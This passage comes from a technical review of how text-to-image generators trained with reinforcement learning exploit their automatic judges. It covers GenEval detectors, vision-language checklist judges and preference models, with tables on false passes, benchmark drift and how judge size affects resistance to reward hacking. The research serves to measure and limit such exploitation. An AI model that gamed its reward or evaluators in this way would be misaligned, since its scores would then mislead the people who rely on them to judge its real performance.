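| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
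| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |

MANIQA, another model that rates image quality, and the Aesthetic Score scored the defective image higher more often than the clean one, by margins unlikely to be chance. HPS and DeQA did little better than guessing. The three measures that clearly fell while Hong and colleagues trained the small Janus-Pro are therefore among the worst at detecting a duplicated leg. They respond more to colour and visual appeal, so their decline is good evidence that the pictures became duller, which fits the simpler scenes that Hong and colleagues saw. It is weak evidence about whether the objects became more deformed.

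UnifiedReward seldom scored a defective image above the other image in its pair, though it often scored the two equally. Its scores showed no consistent trend during the same training, so they give no evidence that defects increased, but they don't rule out an increase.

Liu and colleagues' result holds up better under the same scrutiny. ImageReward and UnifiedReward, the two scores in this comparison that best distinguished clean images from defective ones, both fell when the policy trained without a penalty and rose when it trained with one. ImageReward dropped by half under the GenEval reward. DeQA, which misses many malformed objects but does measure damaged texture, dropped by almost a third.

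ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores also depend on how well an image matches its prompt, and the DrawBench prompts are unlike the ones used in training. Part of the fall in these scores could therefore come from the unpenalized policy getting worse at following unfamiliar prompts, rather than from lower image quality.

Human ratings would help separate these possibilities, because a person can say whether an image is dull, blurred, deformed or wrong. The closest available evidence is Mao and colleagues' expert comparison, which covers only OCR training. For detector rewards, estimates of how much quality is lost still rely on automatic scores.

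## How much of the measured gain in faithfulness is real?

A policy can get better at following prompts while its images lose quality. The best evidence of this comes from prompts that differ from the training prompts.

Liu and colleagues generated their training prompts with GenEval's own scripts but removed every prompt that matched a test prompt, including those that differed only in the order of two objects, so the policy couldn't have reached 95% by memorising the test. They also trained a policy on 60 of the 80 object classes and tested it on the other 20. Most of what this policy learned about arranging objects carried over to the unseen classes. Its GenEval score on them was 0.90, compared with 0.64 for the original model. Position accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.84, and counting accuracy from 0.53 to 0.86.

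The improvement in counting also carried over to larger numbers, though less well. The policy was trained on prompts for two, three or four objects, and its accuracy on prompts for five or six rose from 13% to 48%. Its accuracy on GenEval's own counting prompts was 95%.

The broadest of these tests used T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark whose objects and relations differ substantially from GenEval's.

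| Skill on T2I-CompBench++ | Original model | After training on the GenEval reward |
|---|---|---|
| Position, left/right/above/below | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Position in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Counting | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Relations other than position, such as "holding" | 0.315 | 0.320 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |

The largest gains were in position and counting, which made up 12 of every 17 training prompts. Scores for texture fell slightly, and those for relations such as "holding" barely changed. The model seems to have learned particular skills, with only small improvements in other aspects of prompt faithfulness.

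### What these tests share with the reward

The tests with unseen classes and larger numbers use the same detector, thresholds and prompt templates as the training reward. T2I-CompBench++ has different prompts, but *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the original T2I-CompBench also relies on specialised models such as object detectors and image-text matching networks. Higher scores on these tests could therefore reflect errors that the models share as well as real skill. If a policy learned to draw fragments that the detector counts as extra giraffes, it could do the same with zebras, and another detector might count those fragments too.

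The policy's tendency to space animals out could also raise the scores. Suppose the original model correctly draws five overlapping zebras, but the detector finds only four and the image fails. A policy that draws the five zebras apart will pass, although both images are correct. This could account for some of the rise from 0.13 to 0.48.

An OCR reader is a more independent test because it has little in common with an object detector. Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward for 1,860 steps without a KL penalty, then measured how accurately it rendered text, which the reward does not measure. GenEval rose from 0.63 to 0.94, but text accuracy rose only from 0.58 to 0.59. With their corrected update rule, GenEval reached 0.95 and text accuracy rose to 0.71.

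The detector's mistakes can't easily explain the second result, so it is good evidence of a wider improvement, although larger and plainer objects might also make lettering easier to read. The result suggests that damage from the uncorrected training had cancelled out a similar improvement. The effect was much smaller on FLUX.1-dev, where text accuracy stayed at 0.60 with the uncorrected update and reached 0.63 with the corrected one.

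### How the GenEval scorer drifted from human judgement

When Ghosh and colleagues released GenEval in 2023, its scorer agreed with people on 83% of images. Kamath and colleagues tested whether it still matched human judgement on newer generators. They collected images for all 553 prompts from eight models released between 2022 and 2025, and three people assessed each image. For six of the models, they repeated the test with prompts that a language model had expanded with more detail. The scorer and the annotators always compared the image with the original prompt.

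The annotators answered two yes/no questions: whether the image matched the prompt, and whether its objects were well formed. Asking both helped them distinguish an ugly but correct image from a wrong one. All three annotators agreed on 85.1% of the images, and the majority decided the rest.

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | GenEval score, rewritten prompts | Human score, rewritten prompts |
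|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 79.2% | 85.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 82.5% | 92.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 87.2% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 82.1% | 96.7% |

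The scorer was within about three percentage points of the human score for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, in which the scorer stays the same while generators produce images less like the ones it was built for. They point out that papers often claim progress from gains of two or three points, which are far smaller than the 17.7-point error.

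The drift can also rank generators in the wrong order. Without rewriting, FLUX.1-dev scored almost seven points below Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but people rated them within about two points of each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored six points below Qwen-Image, although people rated it slightly higher.

The scorer's rule for positions is one source of error. In a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, the bounding boxes of the two objects overlap heavily, so the scorer is likely to reject it. A generator that draws realistic scenes from unusual angles will produce more of these overlaps than one that places two objects side by side on a blank background.

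Judging by the human scores, GenEval also has little room left for improvement. With rewritten prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of the images from four of the generators. Rewriting alone raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 77.0% to 92.8%. Suppose reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Image's GenEval score on rewritten prompts from 87.2% to 95%. Since people already accept 94.8% of its images, at most 5.2 of those 7.8 points could come from more images being correct. The rest would have to come from images that suit the scorer better.

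### What a score of 95% can mean

Kamath and colleagues didn't test Flow-GRPO's policy, but their numbers help to put limits on how much of its gain can be real. A GenEval score depends on three quantities:

score = c · p + (1 − c) · f

Here c is the share of images that people would call correct, p is the share of correct images that the scorer passes, and f is the share of wrong images that it passes. The score is a weighted average of p and f, so it can't exceed the larger of the two.

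Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is a close relative of the model that Liu and colleagues trained with Flow-GRPO. People judged 75.2% of its images correct and the scorer passed 69.8%, so the scorer passed at most 93% of the correct images (69.8/75.2). If the scorer treated a flawless generator's images the same way, that generator would score at most 0.93. The Flow-GRPO model scored 0.95, which suggests that the scorer passes its correct images more often than Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's, or that it passes nearly all of its wrong ones. The first is much more likely, and it means that training partly fitted the model to the scorer.

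This fitting probably accounts for only a small part of the gain. With p = 0.93 and no false passes, the original model's score of 0.63 corresponds to c = 0.68. If c had stayed at 0.68 during training, the scorer would have to pass at least 84% of the policy's wrong images to produce a score of 0.95. If only half of the measured 32-point gain were real, it would still have to pass at least 69% of them. In Bhatnagar's human-labelled sample, a different detector-based judge passed 9.4% of the wrong images from a Flow-GRPO model. If f is 0.1 and p has risen to 0.98, then c is about 0.97, and about 29 of the 32 points are real.

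The weak point in this argument is f, which exploitation would increase and which nobody has measured for the scorer used in training. Human scores for untrained generators can't settle the question. The scorer rates those generators too low, but it could rate a policy too high after thousands of updates that favor images it accepts.

Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) improved Qwen-Image-2512 without using the scorer as a reward, which makes their paper, *UniEvo-VL*, a useful comparison. They had a vision-language model criticise the generator's pictures and rewrite the prompts to address the mistakes, then trained the generator to produce from the original prompt what it would have produced from the rewritten one. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the critic, the generator's GenEval score rose from 0.747 to 0.882. Its accuracy rose from 95.3% to 98.8%, according to a Gemini-based judge that checked each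 detail of the prompt separately.

These results show that the GenEval score can rise substantially even when the generator isn't trained directly on the detector's output. They also support the evidence that the GenEval scorer rejects correct images. After training, the Gemini judge marked about 1.2% of details as wrong. GenEval's prompts contain about four details at most, so at that rate no more than about 5% of the images could have a mistake, yet the GenEval scorer failed 11.8%. If the Gemini judge is right, more than half of the rejected images were correct. A policy trained on the GenEval reward would have learned to avoid such images, and its score would have risen further without any gain in faithfulness.

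### Harder prompts and Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues built a replacement benchmark, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts. It keeps the templates but combines more requirements. The vocabulary has 40 objects, half of them outside the detector's COCO classes, along with 18 colours, materials and patterns, nine relations, and the numbers two to seven. Each object, attribute, number or relation counts as one "atom", so "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. There are 100 prompts for each atom count from three to ten.

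People checked each atom separately. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, getting 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts, because a prompt counts as correct only if every atom in it is right. If every atom had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, 62% of three-atom prompts would be fully correct but only 20% of ten-atom prompts, with an average of 38% across the benchmark. A generator can therefore do very well on GenEval's short prompts and still get most of this benchmark's prompts wrong. Counting, positions and actions such as "chasing" were hardest. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly only 60% of the time.

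To score the images automatically, Kamath and colleagues introduced Soft-TIFA. It asks a vision-language model one question per atom and records the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates the share of atoms that are correct:

AM = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N

The geometric mean drops much further when a single atom fails, so it is closer to a judgement of the whole prompt:

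GM = (P₁ · P₂ · … · P_N)^(1/N)

Suppose the pigs stand next to the sheep instead of jumping over it. If the model gives 0.95 to each of the four correct atoms and 0.10 to the jump, the arithmetic mean is 0.78 and the geometric mean is 0.61. If it gives the jump 0.001 instead, the arithmetic mean drops only to 0.76, but the geometric mean drops to 0.24.

Kamath and colleagues measured the probability that each score ranks a random correct image above a random wrong one. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, this was 94.5% for the geometric mean, 92.4% for VQAScore's single question and 91.6% for the original TIFA.

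The geometric mean works better for ranking images than for estimating how many are correct. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6, while people found 31.0% of its images fully correct, and it was too high for the other seven generators as well. It can also rise without any change in correctness. If the judge's probability for every atom of an already correct image goes from 0.80 to 0.95, the score rises by 0.15. A policy that makes its objects easier to recognise would therefore score higher, as it would with a detector.

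Question-answering judges drift too. Kamath and colleagues repeated the test with three judges released between August 2024 and September 2025. With VQAScore's single question, each judge agreed well with people on generators older than itself but less well on newer ones. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA, possibly because its simple questions depend less on the overall look of an image. They warn that this smaller decline could grow over a longer period.

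Repeating the evaluation with a second judge can help show whether a gain is real. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 scores from the official Qwen3-VL-8B judge and from InternVL3.5-38B on the same questions. If only the official judge's score rises, the improvement is probably specific to that judge, but even when both scores rise, the judges may share a mistake.

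Gains that look large on GenEval can be modest on harder prompts. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2512 separately for each benchmark, using the same method and critic. Its score rose by 13.5 points on GenEval but by only 2.9 points on GenEval 2, from 32.6 to 35.5. They report a much bigger improvement on GenEval 2 for Qwen-Image-2.1, from 13.3 to 40.4, and all three training runs improved. But this model started at less than half the other's score, even though they describe it as the stronger of the two. Some of its improvement may therefore have come from fixing a problem in how it handled these prompts before training, rather than from learning to do something new.

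### Long prompts from real users

Template prompts make scoring simpler, but people rarely write prompts that way. For Arena-T2I Hard, Ban and colleagues selected 310 prompts that users submitted to Arena between January and March 2026. The prompts average about 430 words, with about 30 yes/no questions each. One describes a woman with two pupils in each eye, a tattoo with specified words on her right collarbone and a silver cross in her left ear, among dozens of other details.

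Gemini 3 Flash scored eleven commercial systems on the Arena-T2I Hard prompts and on DPG-Bench, an older benchmark whose prompts average about 70 words. The systems scored between 0.89 and 0.97 on DPG-Bench, but between 0.52 and 0.86 on Arena-T2I Hard. Ten of the eleven were within 0.023 of each other on DPG-Bench, where a difference between two systems means very little, but ranged from 0.61 to 0.86 on Arena-T2I Hard.

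These scores measure the share of details that are right, so they overstate how often the whole image is right. If a system had an independent 85.5% chance of getting each of 30 details right, fewer than 1% of its images would satisfy the full prompt. Mistakes tend to cluster in the same images, which would make the true share higher, but few images are likely to be fully correct.

Ban and colleagues chose the longest and most demanding prompts they could find, so the results don't describe ordinary use. The judge may also make more mistakes when checking details such as a tiny earring or an extra pupil. Comparing finished systems also can't show how much any of them gained from a faithfulness reward. The comparison does show that systems with near-perfect scores on short prompts can still fail in many ways those scores don't detect, so a policy that reaches such a score hasn't necessarily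 learned to follow the requests people actually make.

Some evidence suggests that training can help with these requests as well. Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a checklist reward and PickScore together, and the resulting model beat the next-best training method by 5.2% on Arena-T2I Hard and by 3.7% on DPG-Bench. Arena-T2I Hard uses a different judge model from the one that gave the training reward, but Gemini 3 Pro generated the questions for both the benchmark and the reward. The trained model may therefore have an advantage on the kinds of detail that Gemini's questions tend to cover.

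### Human ratings of prompt content

People can check the number of objects or the spelling of a word in an image without any of these models, but few human evaluations of trained policies measure this accuracy separately. Wang and colleagues came close by having people compare 100 pairs of images for the GenEval task and 100 for the OCR task, with separate verdicts on image quality, match with the prompt and overall quality. They report a clear advantage for their corrected method in image quality and overall quality, but don't claim one for match with the prompt.

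One would expect that if two policies with nearly the same reward follow prompts about equally well. However, both images in each pair came from trained policies, so the comparison can't show whether either policy follows prompts better than the original model.

Ban and colleagues collected 1,899 votes on pairs of images, with one image in each pair coming from the policy trained on the checklist and PickScore. People preferred that policy's image to one from the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in 55.9% of pairs, and to one from a policy trained on PickScore alone in 56.2%. With about 300 pairs per comparison, these results are only about two standard errors above an even split.

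The second comparison is more useful because its two policies differ mainly in the checklist. But people cast a single vote for the better image, and such votes are a poor measure of whether an image shows what the prompt asked for. Recraft V4, for example, ranked 29th in the public voting but fourth of the eleven systems on Arena-T2I Hard.

For lettering, the separate votes on text accuracy in Cui and colleagues' user study support a real gain, but that gain came from a vision-language judge's reward, not an ordinary OCR score. For detector rewards, Bhatnagar's labels cover images from the same generator with and without Flow-GRPO training. Those images were preselected, so the labels don't measure how much training improved a typical image.

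Researchers could fill this gap by asking people Kamath and colleagues' two questions about images from the same generator before and after detector training. With 553 prompts, two versions of the generator and three annotators per image, the study would need 3,318 annotations, one-seventh as many as Kamath and colleagues collected.

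## Do stronger judges resist exploitation better?

One judge can be stronger than another in several ways. It may agree with people more often on ordinary generated images, or be more sensitive to defects such as a fifth leg or a broken letter. It may also simply be a larger model, or one that writes out its reasoning.

A judge can have some of these properties and lack others. Qwen3-VL-8B reads ordinary lettering well but misses nearly all malformed characters. Hong and colleagues describe structural defects as a blind spot of every reward type they studied. Larger judges aren't always more accurate. *MJ1* (2026), which trains a judge to ground its reasoning in the image, reports that the judge outperformed models orders of magnitude larger.

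Resistance to exploitation is separate from accuracy on a fixed set of images. A resistant judge keeps rejecting wrong images while an image generator trains against it. A fixed test set can't measure this, because its images don't change in response to the judge's scores.

### How a small error rate grows

Suppose 2% of a policy's images satisfy a hard prompt, and the judge passes all of these but also passes 5% of the wrong images. Out of every 100 images, it passes 2 correct ones and an average of 4.9 wrong ones, so about 71% of the rewarded images are wrong. If the judge passes only 1% of the wrong images, that share falls to about 33%. Better accuracy therefore helps a great deal, but about a third of the rewards still go to wrong images even when the judge classifies about 99% of all images correctly.

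Training then changes the mixture. Bhatnagar analyses an idealised case in which training reaches the optimum of a pass/fail reward minus a KL penalty with weight β. The probability of every passing image then rises by the same factor, e^(1/β), relative to every failing image. He applies the formula to images that are truly correct or wrong, but it also holds for a judge's verdicts.

The table uses a factor of 1,000 for the hard prompt, which raises the pass rate from 3% to 97% when the judge passes 1% of wrong images.

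| Wrong images passed before training | Pass rate after training | Correct images after training | False passes after training | Wrong images passed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.7% | 28.6% | 70.1% | 98.1% |
| 1% | 96.8% | 65.0% | 31.8% | 91.0% |
| 0.1% | 95.5% | 91.1% | 4.5% | 50.0% |

The judge gives every image the same verdict as before. The share of wrong images it passes rises from 1% to 91% because training has removed most of the wrong images it rejects. The pass rates are nearly the same in all three rows, so a developer who looked only at the reward couldn't tell a policy that is right 91% of the time from one that is right 29% of the time.

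The formula keeps the ratio of false passes to correct ones fixed, but real training can move it in either direction. A trick such as painting the requested number on a wall works for many prompts, so a policy could learn it from all of them. Real skills can also carry over between prompts. One of Bhatnagar's test prompts asks for a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. He found no correct image among 1,024 from the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but the Flow-GRPO version generated the scene correctly without having trained on that prompt.

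The trained model presumably learned how to place objects from easier prompts. If half the images for a prompt are correct and the judge passes 1% of the wrong ones, only about 1% of the rewarded images are wrong. The mix of training prompts can therefore matter as much as the judge's accuracy.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

The best available accuracy figures for judges that answer checklists come from the *Arena-T2I Hard* experiments. Ban and colleagues compared four candidate judges with one person's answers to 1,810 questions. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate at 93.0%, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 91.9%, a difference of about 20 answers. Ban and colleagues chose Qwen3.5-27B as their training judge because it was easier to run at the scale they needed.

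Overall accuracy doesn't measure how often a judge wrongly says "yes", which is the error that rewards missing content. Qwen3.5-27B gave about 147 wrong answers, for an accuracy of 91.9%. Suppose the right answer is "yes" to 1,450 of the questions and "no" to the other 360. The judge would have passed 41% of the unmet requirements if all its errors were wrong "yes" answers, and none if they were all wrong "no" answers.

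Accuracy per question also overstates accuracy per image. If mistakes were independent, a judge with 91.9% accuracy per question would answer all 18 questions about an image correctly 22% of the time, and a judge with 93.0% accuracy would do so 27% of the time.

Developers can reduce false passes by making the judge stricter. *IGENBENCH* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check generated infographics, which combine charts with text and illustrations. The judge was told to fail anything ambiguous or only partly correct, and an infographic passed only if it passed every question. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, passed 90% of the questions, but only 49% of its infographics passed every one.

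Requiring every answer to be "yes" filters out images with several mistakes much better than images with one. If a judge wrongly answers "yes" for 20% of unmet requirements, an image with three independent mistakes passes 0.8% of the time, but an image with one mistake passes 20% of the time. As a policy improves, more of its wrong images have only one mistake, such as an infographic with a bar slightly too tall for the number on its label.

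### What happens when a model selects the images

Even choosing the best of several images, a mild form of optimisation, makes judges less reliable. In Bhatnagar's human-labelled sample, a vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B, had picked each of the original generator's images from 16 candidates, while no model had selected the images from the Flow-GRPO version. He repeated the test with a new draw of images and two more judges. The table shows the share of wrong images that each judge passed.

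| Judge | Wrong picks passed, first round | Wrong picks passed, second round | Wrong Flow-GRPO images passed, first round | Wrong Flow-GRPO images passed, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.7% | 40.9% | 18.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.1% | 35.7% | 14.6% | 7.9% |
| Idefics3-8B | 32.2% | 35.7% | 17.7% | 10.1% |
| Detector-based judge | 13.6% | 16.5% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge passed a smaller share of wrong picks than the 8-billion-parameter one, but only by 1.6 points in one round and 5.2 in the other. It also passed fewer of the correct picks, 90.7% compared with 95.0% in the first round, so part of its small advantage came from being stricter overall rather than from better distinguishing correct picks from wrong ones.

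Idefics3-8B comes from another developer and builds on a different language model, but its results are almost the same. Vision-language models seem to share many mistakes, so a policy that exploits one judge may also exploit a second judge of the same kind. The detector-based judge passed fewer than half as many of the wrong picks, although it also rejected more correct ones.

Bhatnagar also tried a larger picker, with 38 billion parameters. By human judgement, it picked a correct image for 75.4% of the prompts, compared with 71.1% for the 8-billion-parameter picker choosing from the same images. More than half of the net gain came from prompts that specify numbers for two kinds of object, where the share of correct picks rose from 33% to 48%.

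He warns that some of this gain may be luck. When he averaged over all possible sets of 16 images and used his automatic judges, the 38-billion-parameter model scored less than one point higher than the smallest picker. A 14-billion-parameter model scored higher than both.

Letting the small picker choose from 32 images instead of 16 raised its share of correct images only from 58.8% to 60.3%, according to the automatic judges. Reinforcement learning applies much more optimization pressure than choosing among 32 images, and none of these models served as a training reward, so we can't tell from this experiment how quickly each would fail in training.

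### The case for larger judges

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, make the strongest case that larger judges resist exploitation better. They trained judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used each as a reward for two generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0.

Their judge receives the prompt, a new image and a reference image, and is asked whether the new image is better. The reward is the judge's probability of answering "yes". Before reinforcement learning, the judge chooses the references by comparing several images from the generator and keeping the best. The comparison resembles a preference reward, but the published instruction is to consider whether the objects, text, style and surroundings match the prompt.

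Human evaluators then checked whether the trained generators' images showed the main elements of each prompt in a 240-prompt benchmark, which has a maximum score of 100. The table also gives each judge's accuracy at predicting which of two images people preferred, on held-out pairs from its training data and on pairs from public datasets.

| Judge size (parameters) | Accuracy, own data | Accuracy, public data | FLUX.1-dev, human score | Seedream 3.0, human score |
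|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

This is good evidence that larger judges can make better rewards, because people did the final scoring. For Seedream, the largest judge produced a gain of 10.7 points and the smallest a gain of 0.8. But for FLUX.1-dev, the smallest judge produced more than half of the largest judge's gain. The judges also came out in the same order when Wu and colleagues used them to guide a search during generation instead of to train Seedream.

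Accuracy on familiar data predicted these results poorly. Seedream scored 4.2 points higher after training with the 4-billion-parameter judge than with the 2-billion-parameter one, even though the larger judge was less accurate on such data. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on unfamiliar data is a better predictor. The largest judge's result fits that claim, but the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges were equally accurate on public data, and the Seedream scores they produced differed by 2.1 points. With only five judges, the pattern is suggestive at best.

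Wu and colleagues also claim that their large judges resist reward hacking. Their evidence is the spread of rewards during training, measured over windows of 1,000 iterations. Rewards from the small judges soon settled into a narrow band, while those from the 26-billion-parameter judge stayed widely spread. Wu and colleagues interpret a narrow spread as a sign that the policy has collapsed into producing uniform, high-reward images, and a wide spread as a sign that it is still exploring.

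The spread of the rewards can't show whether they are correct. For a pass/fail reward with pass rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the images pass and about 0.05 when 95% pass, regardless of how many passes are false. A policy that had learned the task would produce a narrow spread, while one that fooled the judge on half its images and failed on the rest would produce the widest spread possible. Judges may also differ in how close to 0 or 1 their probabilities tend to be, which would change the spread even on the same images.

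The human scores are more informative, but they don't show that the small judges were exploited. Training with even the 1-billion-parameter judge made both generators more faithful to their prompts, whereas reward hacking in the usual sense would have made them less faithful. The small judges may have stopped being able to tell better images from worse ones sooner. Because the human scores measure only how well the images match the content of the prompts, image quality could still have fallen under any of the judges.

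### Experiments that change only the judge

Other experiments keep the generator and training method fixed and vary the judge's size, scoring method or training data. None had people count false passes at several points during training, so the experiments show which judge leads to a better generator but not which is harder to exploit.

In one of these experiments, Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, compared two judge sizes with the same training prompts and settings. The judge receives an image and the instruction to describe it in detail. Instead of letting it write a description, the program calculates how probable the judge finds the original prompt as an answer:

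r = (1/n) · Σₜ log p(cₜ | c₁ … cₜ₋₁, image, instruction)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the words or word pieces of the prompt. If the prompt mentions four giraffes and the image shows three, the judge should assign a lower probability to the word "four", which lowers the reward.

They trained Z-Image, an open generator, using Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B as judges. They also tried the usual alternative, in which Qwen3-VL-32B writes out a score. Gemini 3 Flash compared each trained generator's images with the original's on 2,000 detailed prompts. The table lists the win percentage minus the loss percentage, followed by scores on three public benchmarks.

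| Reward | Wins minus losses | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIIF-Bench, short prompts | TIIF-Bench, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Z-Image) | – | 0.75 | 86.90 | 84.91 | 83.16 |
| Probability of the prompt, 8B judge | +18.3 | 0.77 | 87.15 | 89.08 | 87.69 |
| Probability of the prompt, 32B judge | +26.8 | 0.82 | 87.92 | 88.50 | 88.94 |
| Written score, 32B judge | −3.3 | 0.76 | 86.86 | 82.40 | 84.64 |

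The larger judge did better on every measure except TIIF-Bench's short prompts, but the scoring method mattered more than the judge's size. With the same 32-billion-parameter model, the two methods led to results 30 points apart, compared with a gap of 8.5 points between the two model sizes.

The written scores seem to have failed mainly because they contained too little information. The judge often gave every image in a rollout group the same score, so all the advantages were zero. When Gemini 3 Flash compared the model trained on these scores with the original model, it called 40.8% of the comparisons ties, versus 3.8% for the model trained with the best reward. A capable judge can therefore provide a poor reward even when the generator isn't exploiting it.

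The size comparison has two weaknesses. Qwen3-VL-32B wrote the training prompts, using the same instruction as in the reward, so the prompts may suit that judge better than the smaller one. Gemini 3 Flash was also instructed to ignore aesthetics and realism, so the comparison would have missed any washed-out colours or smeared texture that training caused.

#### Comparing images and explaining answers

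Wu and colleagues tested whether a judge works better when it compares two images than when it grades one. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, FLUX.1-dev's human score was 71.6 after training on single-image grades and 73.0 after training on comparisons. Seedream's scores were 81.0 and 81.6, respectively.

The choice of reference image made a bigger difference. In a separate test on Seedream, the score was 83.6 with references drawn from the two best of 16 candidates and 80.6 with references drawn from the two worst. A weak reference is easy to beat, so the judge likely gives a "yes" probability close to 1 to many images that differ in faithfulness.

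Training the judge on written explanations also helped. Wu and colleagues used a stronger model's explanations of its own verdicts, which raised Seedream's score from 81.6 to 83.6. During reinforcement learning, however, the judge answers "yes" or "no" before it explains anything, and the reward uses only the probability of that first word. The gain therefore shows that explanations are useful for training, but it doesn't show that reasoning before answering makes a judge more reliable.

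*Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a similar approach for image editing. Its judge learns from written evaluations but returns a score directly, which saves the computation of generating the reasoning each time. The paper reports more stable and effective reinforcement learning, but judging edits is a somewhat different task because the judge must also compare the result with the original image.

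#### More training data

Ban and colleagues trained versions of their preference model on different numbers of human votes, combined each version with checklists, and used each combination to train FLUX.2-dev in the same way. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the trained generator won 53.7% of comparisons with the original when the preference model had learned from about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all 5.6 million. All four versions used the same 27-billion-parameter network, so the improvement came from the additional votes.

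The advantage was much less consistent when this preference model was compared with PickScore, which uses a far smaller network and learned from about 500,000 comparisons. The table shows how often each trained generator beat the version it started from. Ideogram-4 is another open generator, and its runs also included an OCR reward to protect its lettering.

| Training | Grader | With the Arena preference model | With PickScore |
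|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, preference reward alone | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| FLUX.2-dev, preference reward alone | GPT-5.4 | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev, with checklists | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| FLUX.2-dev, with checklists | GPT-5.4 | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| Ideogram-4, preference and OCR rewards | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.6% | 33.4% |
| Ideogram-4, preference and OCR rewards | GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 40.3% |

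For FLUX.2-dev, the graders disagreed about which preference model was the better reward. For Ideogram-4 without checklists, they agreed that the larger model, which had more training data, did more damage when used as the reward. One possible reason is that a model that distinguishes images more finely also gives the policy a clearer signal to follow once higher reward no longer means better images. These are preference rewards, so the result may not carry over to faithfulness.

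### When the judge is capable but the generator gets worse

Ban and colleagues' most important result on faithfulness rewards comes from training FLUX.2-dev on a dependency checklist alone. The judge was Qwen3.6-27B, a successor to the model that answered 91.9% of the test questions correctly. The trained generator won only 36.6% of comparisons with its original version when Gemini 3.5 Flash judged them, and 36.7% when GPT-5.4 did.

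These figures may even make the training look better than it was, because Ban and colleagues saved five versions of the generator during the run and reported the best one's results on the same 1,000 prompts they used to choose it. The comparisons cover overall quality as well as faithfulness. In their examples, detail is washed out, and some of the requested style and scenery is missing.

The washed-out detail is probably not the judge's mistake. The checklist covers whether the requested content is present, and a pale, flat picture can contain all of it, so even a perfect judge would give the same answers. The training set-up also played a part. During training, the generator made images 512 pixels wide in 10 steps, while the graders compared images 1,024 pixels wide made in 50 steps, so no judge could have scored detail that appears only in the larger images.

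The missing style is harder to explain, because Ban and colleagues' checklists are meant to cover styles. The language model that wrote the questions may have left the style out, or the judge may have accepted a faint trace of it. The judge may also have correctly answered "no" while the policy gained more reward from other questions. With about 18 questions per prompt, losing the style lowers the reward by about 0.06, and satisfying two other questions more than makes up for it. Having people answer the same questions about the same images would distinguish these explanations.

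In another of their runs, FLUX.2-dev was trained on preference and checklist rewards together and sometimes replaced a requested illustration style with photorealism. One such prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, which the original model had followed. Ban and colleagues attribute the change to the preference reward, but the checklist didn't prevent it. They note that it can be hard to tell whether a single image is too photorealistic, and easier when it is next to the original model's image. A policy could therefore drift gradually without any single image clearly failing the style question.

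The training method may also have contributed. Ban and colleagues used DiffusionNFT, an alternative to Flow-GRPO that trains on re-noised copies of finished images. When they applied its published recipe, which combines preference, CLIP, detector and OCR rewards, the generator won only 29.0% of comparisons with the original model. Training on their own preference model alone gave 50.7%, so the method doesn't always do this much harm.

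Adding that preference model to the checklist, with the same questions and the same 27-billion-parameter judge, raised the win rate from 36.6% to 58.9%. This suggests that the checklist-only run's lower win rate was due more to what the reward left out than to the judge's mistakes. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the second reward also reduced the checklist's influence, and therefore the benefit of exploiting the judge's mistakes.

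## Which changes to the reward close the loopholes?

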